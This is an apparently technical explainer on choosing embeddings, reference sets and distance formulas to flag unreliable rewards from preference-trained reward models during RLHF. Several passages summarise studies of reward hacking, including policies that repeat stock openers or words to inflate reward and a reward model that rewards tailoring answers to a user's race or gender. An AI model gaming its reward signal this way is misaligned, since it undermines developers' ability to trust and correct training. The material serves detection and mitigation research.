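# Choosing the reference set and embedding for distance scores on preference-trained reward models

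## What a distance score measures and which choices it needs

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it to train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. The comparisons cover only a small part of what a policy can write, and outside that part nothing in the training data ties the score to human judgement. A distance score is meant to detect responses outside that part by measuring how far a new response lies from the reward model's training examples, so that developers can distrust a high reward when the distance is large. The measurement uses embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for a text.

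### From preference pairs to a linear reward

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a person's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The second answer is the chosen response and the first is the rejected one.

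To turn such choices into a score, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A response that leads by 2 points in reward thus has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves it unchanged. This matters later for scoring differences between responses.

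The usual reward model has two parts. A transformer turns the prompt and response into one embedding e(x, y), which has 4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B. A linear head then takes a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

The reward difference within a pair is therefore w · (e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻)). Liu and colleagues point out that if the embeddings are held fixed, fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on the embedding differences. But developers usually train the transformer and the head together.

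The linear head also makes it easy to see how a reward goes wrong far from the data. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding has no bearing on quality, so its true weight is 0, but the two responses in each training pair hardly differed on it and the fitted weight came out at 0.3. While responses differ by at most 0.1 on that coordinate, the error changes the difference in their rewards by at most 0.03 points, which is too little to notice. But a policy that raises the coordinate by 5 increases its reward by 1.5 points without improving quality.

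### Policy drift and overoptimization

Over many steps, reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses away from those of the reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model from which training started. This movement is called policy drift. In a common version of the method, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses that beat the group's mean more likely and the others less likely. The reward model normally stays fixed throughout, so the text it scores becomes less and less like its training data.

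Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied it in a synthetic set-up introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large "gold" reward model labels the preference pairs in place of human annotators, and a smaller proxy reward model is trained on those labels. Researchers can then compare the proxy and gold rewards throughout training. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the original finding was that gold reward rises roughly with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point and then declines. Not every imperfect proxy produces that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere.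 It still ranks all responses correctly, so using it to pick the best of many samples does no systematic harm. The harm comes from errors that correlate with whatever optimization favours.

In a recent case involving real human preferences, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*) trained a policy for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward model. The reward kept climbing on both tasks. On outside benchmarks, however, the policy's counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and its creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Its responses also became repetitive. About 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Their proposed remedy, Dynalize,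 has a second language model write penalties for such habits as they appear. With Dynalize, the policy earned less reward from the reward model but did better on both benchmarks. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not stop the exploitation.

The case also suggests a limit of distance scores. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless and may well lie close to ordinary training examples, so a score computed one response at a time can miss a fault that consists of repetition across responses.

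The standard defence against drift is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which grows as the policy favours text to which the reference policy assigns low probability. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization as of 2026. But KL divergence compares the two policies without using the preference data, so it rises just as fast when the policy moves towards responses those data cover well as when it moves away from them.

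An ensemble is a more direct way to find unreliable rewards. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and penalised responses on which the five disagreed. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, calls ensembles the predominant approach. But a full ensemble multiplies the memory and the compute needed for training and scoring, whereas a distance score needs only one reward model and some stored statistics.

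### Four distances, worked in two dimensions

In this example, the reference set, the examples from which distance is measured, contains four embeddings: (2, 3), (6, 3), (4, 2) and (4, 4). Their mean, or centroid, is μ = (4, 3). They vary more in the first direction (variance 2) than in the second (variance 0.5), and the two directions are uncorrelated. The calculations below use a new embedding, C = (4, 6).

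**Cosine distance to a centroid** compares directions and ignores lengths:

d = 1 − (e · μ) / (‖e‖ ‖μ‖)

For C the dot product is 34 and the lengths are 7.21 and 5, so d = 1 − 34/36.06 = 0.057. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used this formula on three policies. They first trained the policies offline, each with a different strength of constraint towards a reference policy, and then trained them further against three reward models on school mathematics. The most tightly constrained policy wrote the responses closest to the centroid of the reward-model training data, but the three reward models disagreed most about that policy, and it did the most cumulative reward hacking by the paper's measure. With only three policies, a perfect ordering in a given direction turns up by chance one time in six, so the result doesn't establish a general rule, but it suggests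 that closeness to an average is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** drops the centroid and looks for similar individual examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, defined the version in common use. Scale every embedding to length 1, compute the Euclidean distance from the new one to each reference example, and take the k-th smallest:

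d = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = e / ‖e‖

With k = 1, C's distance is 0 because (4, 6) points in the same direction as (2, 3). Without the scaling, C's nearest neighbour would be (4, 4), at a distance of 2.

**Mahalanobis distance** returns to the mean but scales each direction by how much the reference set varies in it. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the reference set:

d = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

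C differs from the mean by (0, 3), so its Mahalanobis distance is √(9/0.5) = 4.24. The point (7, 3) has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but it lies in a direction with more variance, so its Mahalanobis distance is only √(9/2) = 2.12. If the reference set is Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has dimensions. In this example, a reference point would have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as C's about once in 8,000 draws, and at least as large as that of (7, 3) about once in ten.

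The Gaussian shape is an assumption, and the embeddings of Sun and colleagues' image classifiers failed a test for it. In their main comparison without a special training loss, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average and Mahalanobis distance 38%. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five image collections but much worse on the other two. Inverting Σ can also be numerically unstable, and with 4,096 dimensions it requires more than 4,096 reference examples or regularization.

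**The uncentred form** looks similar but measures from the origin, without subtracting a mean:

d = √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here Σᵢ is a sum over the reference embeddings, and λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that keeps M invertible. With λ set to 0, the four examples give M the rows (72, 48) and (48, 38), and C's score is √(896/432) = 1.44. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) derived the score from the linear head in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. If the fitted weights ŵ differ from the ideal weights w*, the error in the reward is (ŵ − w*) · e. This error is at most the size of the weight error, measured with M, times √(eᵀM⁻¹e). Directions with plentiful data have large entries in M, so they contribute little to the score. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but in synthetic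 tests with a gold reward model, the score rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. The score also takes little compute because M⁻¹ can be calculated once in advance.

The table gives all four distances for C and three other points.

| New embedding | Cosine to centroid | Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Mahalanobis | Uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 3) | 0 | 0.142 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B = (7, 3) | 0.028 | 0.059 | 2.12 | 1.07 |
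| C = (4, 6) | 0.057 | 0 | 4.24 | 1.44 |
| D = (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.142 | 4.08 | 0.10 |

C is the most distant point by three of the formulas and the closest by the fourth. D, a very short vector, is extreme by Mahalanobis distance but the closest by the uncentred form. Both results are correct, because Mahalanobis distance measures how untypical a response is, while the uncentred form bounds the error of a linear head. Near the origin, w · e is close to zero whatever the weights are, so errors in the weights have little effect there, however odd the response. An engineer has to know which of the two measures the application needs.

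### The choices, in order

The table varied only the formula, with the vectors and the reference set already given. For real text someone has to settle those first:

1. The unit: the prompt alone, the prompt together with its response, or the difference between two responses to the same prompt.
2. The encoder, meaning the model that produces the vector. It can be the reward model itself or a separate model.
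3. The layer from which to read the vectors, and the pooling rule that turns one vector per token into one per text, such as taking the last token or the mean.
4. The reference set, which fixes what counts as familiar and supplies the centroid, neighbours or covariance for the formula.
5. The test: which bad rewards the score ought to catch, and how often it catches them.
6. The use, for instance as a penalty on the reward, a filter on responses or a signal to stop training.

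"Distance to the training data" is undefined until the first four choices are fixed, because texts have no coordinates until an encoder, a layer and a pooling rule supply them. The order matters because early choices constrain later ones. A score on difference vectors needs a reference set of differences, and changing the encoder makes every stored mean and covariance unusable. The test and the use determine how to interpret the number. A Mahalanobis distance of 4.24 is very large in two dimensions but very small in 4,096, where a typical member of a Gaussian reference set lies about 64 from the mean.

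Published scores differ on nearly all of these choices, including the formula. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict a hidden state of the frozen reward model and treats a large prediction error as the sign of an unfamiliar response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance inside InfoRM, a reward model with an extra compressed layer trained to keep what predicts preferences and discard the rest.

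| Score | Vector | Reference set | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last-layer embedding of the reward model | All chosen and rejected responses | Uncentred form |
| *RewardUQ*, Bayesian linear head | Embedding from a pretrained model | Chosen-minus-rejected differences | Uncentred form |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Mean over tokens, penultimate layer of a reward model | A sample of reward-model training examples | Cosine to centroid |
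| Miao and colleagues | InfoRM's compressed layer | Responses from the SFT model | Mahalanobis |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Hidden state of the reward model | Fresh samples from the policy | Prediction error |

Changing the formula or the encoder can stop a distance score from detecting reward hacking. Miao and colleagues compared three formulas on the same responses in the same compressed layer, with one 7-billion-parameter model and one dataset. GPT-4 had labelled the responses that showed signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or repetition. Mahalanobis distance separated those responses from the normal ones, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not. When they plotted responses in the feature space of a standard reward model instead, the outliers were scattered and many were not hacked. This evidence is limited because the labels are GPT-4's and the comparison of formulas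 covers a single case.

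## Scoring the prompt alone or the prompt with its response

A prompt-level score u(x) depends only on the prompt, while a response-level score u(x, y) also depends on the response. The prompt-level score takes less compute because developers can calculate it once per prompt, before the policy generates any responses. But it can't detect policy drift, because reinforcement learning changes the responses, not the prompts.

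### Why a prompt-level score stays constant during training

Developers usually choose the prompts before training starts and draw from the same collection at every step. The average of u(x) therefore stays the same throughout training, apart from sampling noise.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, suppose the first coordinate depends only on the prompt and the second only on the response. A prompt-level Mahalanobis distance then uses only the first coordinate. If drift moves an embedding from (4, 3) to (4, 6), the prompt-level distance stays at 0, while the response-level distance rises from 0 to 4.24.

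Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived the same point from probabilities. They compared how likely a preference pair is under the current policy π with how likely it was under the SFT model that produced the training data. The probability of drawing the prompt appears in both and cancels, which leaves

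w = π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / (π_SFT(y⁺ | x) π_SFT(y⁻ | x))

The whole shift is therefore in the responses. Their simplest demonstration has only one prompt. Each response is a point in a plane, the true reward is a wavy surface over that plane, and a small neural network learns the reward from pairs sampled around the centre. The network ranks pairs well at first. As the policy moves outwards, the network's accuracy drops, and the true reward improves for a while and then gets worse. With one prompt, a score based on the prompt alone stays the same throughout the run, so no threshold on it could show when the reward model stopped being reliable.

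Ackermann and colleagues also used a heavily flattened version of w to reweight the original preference pairs and retrain the reward model for the current policy's responses, without new labels. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries, measured with a gold reward model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Much of the gain may have come from also measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

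Response-level scores can detect drift, at least in a suitable embedding space, such as the compressed layer where Miao and colleagues separated hacked responses from normal ones.

Conversations are a partial exception. From the second turn on, the prompt contains earlier replies, so the policy's drift enters the prompt if the policy writes those replies during training, but not if the conversation history is fixed.

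### A prompt-level penalty cancels

A developer might still subtract u(x) from the reward, hoping to make the policy more cautious on unfamiliar prompts. For one prompt, the policy would then maximise

J = Σ_y π(y | x) [r(x, y) − u(x)] = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − u(x)

The second form follows because the probabilities sum to 1. Its last term doesn't contain the policy, so its gradient is zero. The penalty therefore lowers the average reward the developer sees but doesn't change what the policy learns to write.

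In practice, training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, weighting each one by its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. For a group of responses to one prompt, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − u(x)) − mean(rⱼ − u(x)) = rᵢ − mean(rⱼ)

The penalty therefore cancels exactly in every group. It still cancels in methods that also divide by the group's standard deviation, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), because subtracting a constant doesn't change the standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict the average reward for a prompt, so the penalty cancels once that network has learned u(x). Until then, the penalty only adds noise.

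The table follows four responses to one prompt, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a prompt penalty of 0.5 | Response penalty | Advantage with the response penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The prompt penalty lowers every reward by 0.5 and the mean from 3 to 2.5, so the advantages don't change. The response penalty treats the fourth response as unfamiliar and cuts its reward from 6 to 2, which lowers the mean to 2. The fourth response now has an advantage of zero, and training favours the third instead.

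Any response-level score is the sum of its average for the prompt and a remainder that differs between responses. By the same algebra, only the remainder affects the advantages. Suppose four responses to an unusual prompt have distances of 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.0. All four are large, but using them as penalties changes the advantages by at most 0.1. A score that includes the response can therefore behave almost like a prompt-level score, for instance when a long prompt dominates the pooled vector.

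Engineers can check for this by scoring several responses to each prompt and measuring what share of the variance lies between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports this share for the rewards from six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. The share was between 0.34 and 0.64, although the human ratings showed almost no variation between prompts. Computing it for a distance score would show how much of the score's variation can influence training.

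Embedding only the response would miss a different kind of problem, because a reward depends on how the prompt and response fit together. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) took prompts that mention a person's race or gender, swapped that attribute, and scored identical responses under both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model. The rewards were systematically higher under the white and male versions. A bonus that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels in GRPO's subtraction, as shown above. But each response also earned a bonus under the prompt the policy had written it for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender on the reward model's own scale. That bonus depends on the combination of prompt and response, so it does not cancel, and GRPO rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.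 A response-only score could not detect this because it would be identical under both versions.

### An early test of shifted prompts and shifted responses

The cancellation argument shows which scores can influence training, but whether unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses reduce the reward model's accuracy more has to be measured. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured the two effects separately. It used an open reward model built on DeBERTa, a text encoder far smaller than the models in use today. Each prompt was a text to summarise, and the two responses were summaries that people had compared. The reward model was trained on English data, so the researchers created unfamiliar inputs by machine-translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, German or Spanish. They then counted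 how often the reward model still preferred the summary that people had preferred.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% | 63.11% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% | 72.84% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% | 77.12% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted example scores higher than a randomly chosen unshifted one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

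Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. With the responses already translated, translating the prompts too lowered accuracy by only another 1.25 points. Results were nearly the same for all three languages.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, raising the probability in steps. Accuracy again depended more on the responses than on the prompts, and even completely random prompts lowered it less than they expected. This may be because a reward model can often pick out the better-written of two summaries without the source text. Mildly scrambled responses produced the worst calibration, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavily scrambled responses, confidence fell as well. The researchers caution that people's original preferences may not hold for heavily scrambled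 text. The mild range matters more for policy training anyway, because a drifting policy passes through it first.

The last column of the table concerns a detector, but not a distance. LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score from image classification:

E = −log(exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

The energy score uses only the two rewards and treats low rewards as a sign of unfamiliar input. It was chosen partly because distance scores need the reward model's training data, which developers don't always release. The energy score separated shifted responses from familiar ones better than it separated shifted prompts, but neither result is strong. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the unshifted examples, it also accepted roughly 70% of the shifted ones in both cases.

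The energy score is also poorly suited to detecting drift. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt lowers the energy by that constant, and Bradley–Terry training leaves the constant undetermined. Policy training also raises rewards, and lower energy counts as more familiar. A pair with rewards 1 and 2 has an energy of −2.31, while a pair with rewards 5 and 6 has an energy of −6.31. An overoptimized policy would therefore look safer as its proxy reward rose.

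Translation is a rough stand-in for policy drift. A drifting policy usually keeps writing in the same language but changes its length, tone, formatting or stock phrases, as with the counselling policy that came to open most replies with "Okay". Translation is also independent of the reward. It alters both the chosen and the rejected summary, and the resulting errors can overstate or understate quality, whereas policy training favours responses whose quality the reward model overstates. A reward model might rank 65% of translated pairs correctly and still give a few strange responses enormous rewards, and a policy would learn to produce those responses.

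Machine translation also introduces mistakes, and it is uncertain how large a shift it produces. LeVine and colleagues noted that translating text affected the reward model about as much as scrambling 15% of the words, and conjectured that multilingual pretraining had already placed the other languages close to English. Their experiment is good evidence that this reward model was more sensitive to responses than to prompts, but it is little help in estimating how large the effect of real drift would be.

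### Controlled tests on later reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, built a response shift much closer to real drift. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. They then generated new responses to its validation prompts with Llama 3 8B Instruct and with a Llama 3 8B model after several further rounds of preference training, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with the same human labellers for both.

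They aimed to compare two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has the linear head described in the previous section. An implicit reward model comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, and its reward is the amount by which that training raised the log-probability of a response. With Gemma 2B as the base, the explicit model was more accurate under both shifts. We can't tell from these results which shift does more harm, because the two tests differ in task, training data and labellers. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues changed prompts and responses together. An explicit Gemma 2B reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.5% on held-out pairs and averaged 65.6% on five other preference datasets.

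Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested newer models by changing only the responses. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The explicit models' accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.5%, a somewhat larger drop than LeVine and colleagues had found with DeBERTa.

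To test a change of topic, Razin and colleagues evaluated the same models on mathematics and code, where the explicit models scored 62.1% and the implicit models 72.0%. The prompts, the responses and the difficulty of the comparisons all changed. The implicit models had scored only 64.6% on familiar data, so accuracy on a new topic doesn't depend only on how unfamiliar it is. When explicit models were trained on mathematics instead, they scored 97.1% on new mathematics pairs but 50.5% on general chat and code, which is about chance. Unfamiliar topics can make a reward model useless, but the prompt alone may be enough to detect them.

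*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 26 reward models on chat data. It applied five kinds of change to the prompts, such as typos, extra spaces and an irrelevant web link, and five to the responses, including synonyms, added length and translation. It then tested whether each change caused a statistically significant drop in each model's confidence in the better response. Translating the responses did so in 22 of the 26 models. Appending an irrelevant web link, the prompt change that affected the most models, did so in 13. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model from the race and gender experiment, showed no significant drop from any prompt change but a clear one from translated responses.

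The comparison is uneven, though, because a typo or a stray link is a much smaller change than a new language. Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models have overfitted to particular winning styles and wordings. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the response changes were larger. Of these experiments, only LeVine and colleagues' applied the same change to prompts and responses, and it used one small, old reward model. The later results agree on the direction of the difference but don't establish its size on current models.

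### What prompt-level scores are good for

A prompt-level term cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt, but it affects comparisons across prompts. Suppose two responses to prompt A have rewards 1 and 5, two responses to prompt B have rewards 3 and 4, and a developer keeps the best two for a training set. Without a prompt penalty, the developer keeps one response from each prompt. A penalty of 2.5 on prompt A lowers its rewards to −1.5 and 2.5, so the developer keeps both responses to B instead.

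Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed that a term that depends only on the prompt can greatly change which responses are selected. They selected the top 30% of responses from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, before and after subtracting from each reward an estimate of the average reward for its prompt. The subtraction didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked against each other, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the replacements came disproportionately from prompts with worse responses. A distance penalty is a different prompt-level term and might improve the selection, but it can change it just as much. Developers who filter data with a distance penalty should check the quality of the remaining responses and which kinds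 of prompts were removed.

Before paying for more human comparisons, a developer can embed a large pool of candidate prompts and look for those far from the existing preference data. This needs no responses, so it takes little compute even for millions of prompts. New labels could repair failures like those of the reward models that fell to 50.5% outside mathematics. The most distant prompts will often include garbled text and near-copies of one another, so it makes sense to remove both before labeling. It also makes sense to collect responses from the current policy, since new prompts with old-style responses would do little to cover drift.

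Multiplying a prompt's advantages by a weight between 0 and 1 reduces its influence on the policy, whereas subtracting u(x) from the reward has no effect. In the worked example, a weight of 0.5 turns advantages of −2, −1, 0 and 3 into −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5, which halves the prompt's influence. A weight of 0 drops the prompt. With GRPO, the weight must be applied after dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by 0.5 beforehand would halve both the deviations and the standard deviation, so the weight would cancel, as u(x) does.

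*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) proposes a filter of this type. Many reward models do well on some categories of text, such as chat, and badly on others, such as reasoning. The method adds a small classifier to the last-layer embedding of a frozen 7-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, and trains it on synthetic examples to recognise inputs from the weak categories, so that developers can discard them. The classifier came close to the accuracy of the paper's ideal detector. Because the method uses a trained classifier, this result supports filtering inputs more than it supports any particular distance score.

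Dropping a prompt also has a drawback. The policy gets no training on that topic, but its behaviour there can still change because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns a bad behaviour on familiar prompts, it may show the same behaviour on the ones that the developer removed.

**Flagging new topics in deployment.** After release, the set of prompts is no longer fixed because users bring up new subjects. A rising average of u(x) shows that the preference data covers less of what they ask about. The score is available before the policy answers, so a service that uses a reward model to check or choose responses can decide in advance whether to rely on that model. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one of several responses, a prompt-level score can't change which response is chosen. The service can still use the score to decide when to skip the selection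 and return an ordinary sample, or when to send the case to a human reviewer. It also needs a response-level score for the prompts that pass, since a familiar prompt can still receive a very unfamiliar response.

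## Scoring single responses or differences between two responses

Policy training compares responses to the same prompt, so a penalty that depends only on the prompt cancels. Any reward that two responses share also cancels when developers fit the reward model to people's choices, because a preference is evidence only about the difference between the two rewards. A new response can therefore lie close to thousands of training examples and still differ from its alternatives in a way that no annotator judged.

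A score computed on the difference vector (one response's embedding minus that of another response to the same prompt) can detect this. But it needs a second response, and it can miss an unfamiliar prompt that a single-response score would flag.

### What a preference pair reveals

Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, adding any function of the prompt alone, s(x), to the rewards leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. For example, if one reward model gives two responses to the same prompt 1 and 2 points and another gives them 6 and 7, ordinary preference pairs can't show which is right, however many there are.

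With a linear head, we can work out exactly which weights the pairs inform. Let d be the difference vector of a pair and p = σ(w · d) the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response. If the annotator does prefer it, the log-likelihood has the gradient (1 − p)d with respect to the weights w. If not, the gradient is −pd. The second derivative is −p(1 − p)ddᵀ in both cases. Summing over pairs and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a set of parameters:

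F = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

Liu and colleagues explain that, in large samples, the inverse of the Fisher information F gives the covariance of the fitted parameters w. The variance of an estimated reward difference w · v is then about vᵀF⁻¹v. This has the same form as the squared uncentred distance, except that it uses training differences instead of training responses and weights each pair.

The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.105 when one response leads by 2 points and 0.0066 when it leads by 5. For the same difference vector, one evenly matched pair counts as much as about 38 pairs with a 5-point lead. A matrix that leaves out these weights can make a direction look well covered even if annotators judged only obvious cases along it.

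The other factor, ddᵀ, determines which directions the data cover. Suppose the two responses in every pair have the same value along some direction u, so u · d = 0. Then adding any multiple of u to w does not change the predicted probabilities. The gradients above are all multiples of d, so with fixed embeddings and no weight decay, gradient descent leaves the weight along u at its starting value.

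Some of these shared directions describe the prompt, such as its topic, and contribute a term s(x) that cancels. Others describe properties that could differ between responses but did not in the training data. If developers drew both responses in each pair from one model with the same length limit, the two might hardly differ in length. The labels would then contain almost no evidence about how people value length, but the policy could still change the length of its responses.

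### One dataset, two matrices

Suppose a dataset contains 100 preference pairs, and the two responses in each pair have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). For simplicity, leave out the weights p(1 − p), sum the outer products of the vectors, and add 1 to each diagonal entry to make the matrix invertible. The 200 single responses give

M = diag(20001, 201)

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are 0. The difference between the two responses is (0, 2), so the 100 differences give

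N = diag(1, 401)

The scores in the table use M for single responses and N for differences. The first coordinate has the larger entry in M and the smaller one in N. Every response has a large value on this coordinate, but the two responses in a pair never differ on it.

| New response | Other response | Single-response score | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), as in training | (10, −1) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
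| (20, 1), after policy drift | (10, 1) | 0.158 | 10.0 |
| (30, 1), for a new prompt | (30, −1) | 0.224 | 0.100 |

In the second row, the policy has doubled a property that no annotator compared. The single-response score rises only from 0.100 to 0.158, but the difference (10, 0) scores 100 times as high as a training difference. The high difference score is justified as a warning because the labels contain no evidence about the weight on the first coordinate.

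The exact value of 10 means little, because it depends on the 1 added to the diagonal. Adding 0.01 instead would give a score of 100. Slight variation in the training data wouldn't lower the score much. If half the pairs differed by 0.1 on the first coordinate and the other half by −0.1, the first entry of N would rise to 2 and the score would fall to 7.1.

The third row shows the opposite case, where a new prompt gives both responses a first coordinate of 30. The single-response score is higher than for the drifted response, but the difference between the two responses is (0, 2), exactly as in training, so a linear head can compare them as reliably as it compares the training pairs. Both responses have the same single-response score, so using it as a penalty would not change their advantages.

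### Reference vectors and differences of averages

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved guarantees for a penalty that uses the difference matrix. They assumed fixed embeddings and a true reward that is linear in them. Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ over the training pairs, ē the average embedding of the policy's responses, and v a reference vector. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

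w · (ē − v) − c √((ē − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (ē − v))

The first term is the estimated reward relative to v, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty, with c taken from a bound on the error in the weights. Subtracting v in the first term shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen, but v in the penalty can affect the choice a great deal.

Their example has one prompt and two responses with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), so Σ = diag(0, 1). With λ = 0.01 and no reference vector, (1, 1) scores 10.05 even though it is in the training data, and its score grows without limit as λ approaches 0. With the reference vector v = (1, 0), (1, 1) scores 0.995. Scoring a single response with a matrix built from differences can therefore raise false alarms even on training examples.

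Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case with four possible responses where choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many pairs annotators label. With high probability, the penalised method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. This guarantee requires the training pairs to cover the difference between the best policy's average embedding and v, because the penalty alone won't find the best responses if annotators never compared anything like them.

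Zhang and colleagues use a similar penalty in Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), a training method based on their single-response score, √(eᵀM⁻¹e). AdvPO considers every set of head weights within a distance b of the fitted ones, measured with M, and trains the policy against the least favourable set. Its objective also subtracts the average reward of some reference responses. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. Solving for the least favourable weights leaves

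w · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

along with the usual KL penalty. The formula matches that of Zhu and colleagues, with the average reference response as v. But it measures a difference with a matrix built from single responses.

In the example above, let the reference response have the embedding (10, 1). A policy whose average embedding is (20, 1) has g = (10, 0), and the penalty is 0.071b. A policy whose average embedding is (10, 3) has g = (0, 2), the same as a training difference, and the penalty is 0.141b. AdvPO would give the change that no annotator judged half the penalty of the change that annotators judged 100 times. With N in place of M, the penalties would be 10b for the first policy and 0.100b for the second.

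The same example exposes a gap in the proof behind the score. The proof adapts a step from problems in which each outcome depends on one vector, but the outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between two. Changing the first weight by 1 changes no predicted preference, yet the change has size 141 when measured with M. No number of such pairs could rule out an error of this kind, so the data can't guarantee that the weight error is small when measured with M.

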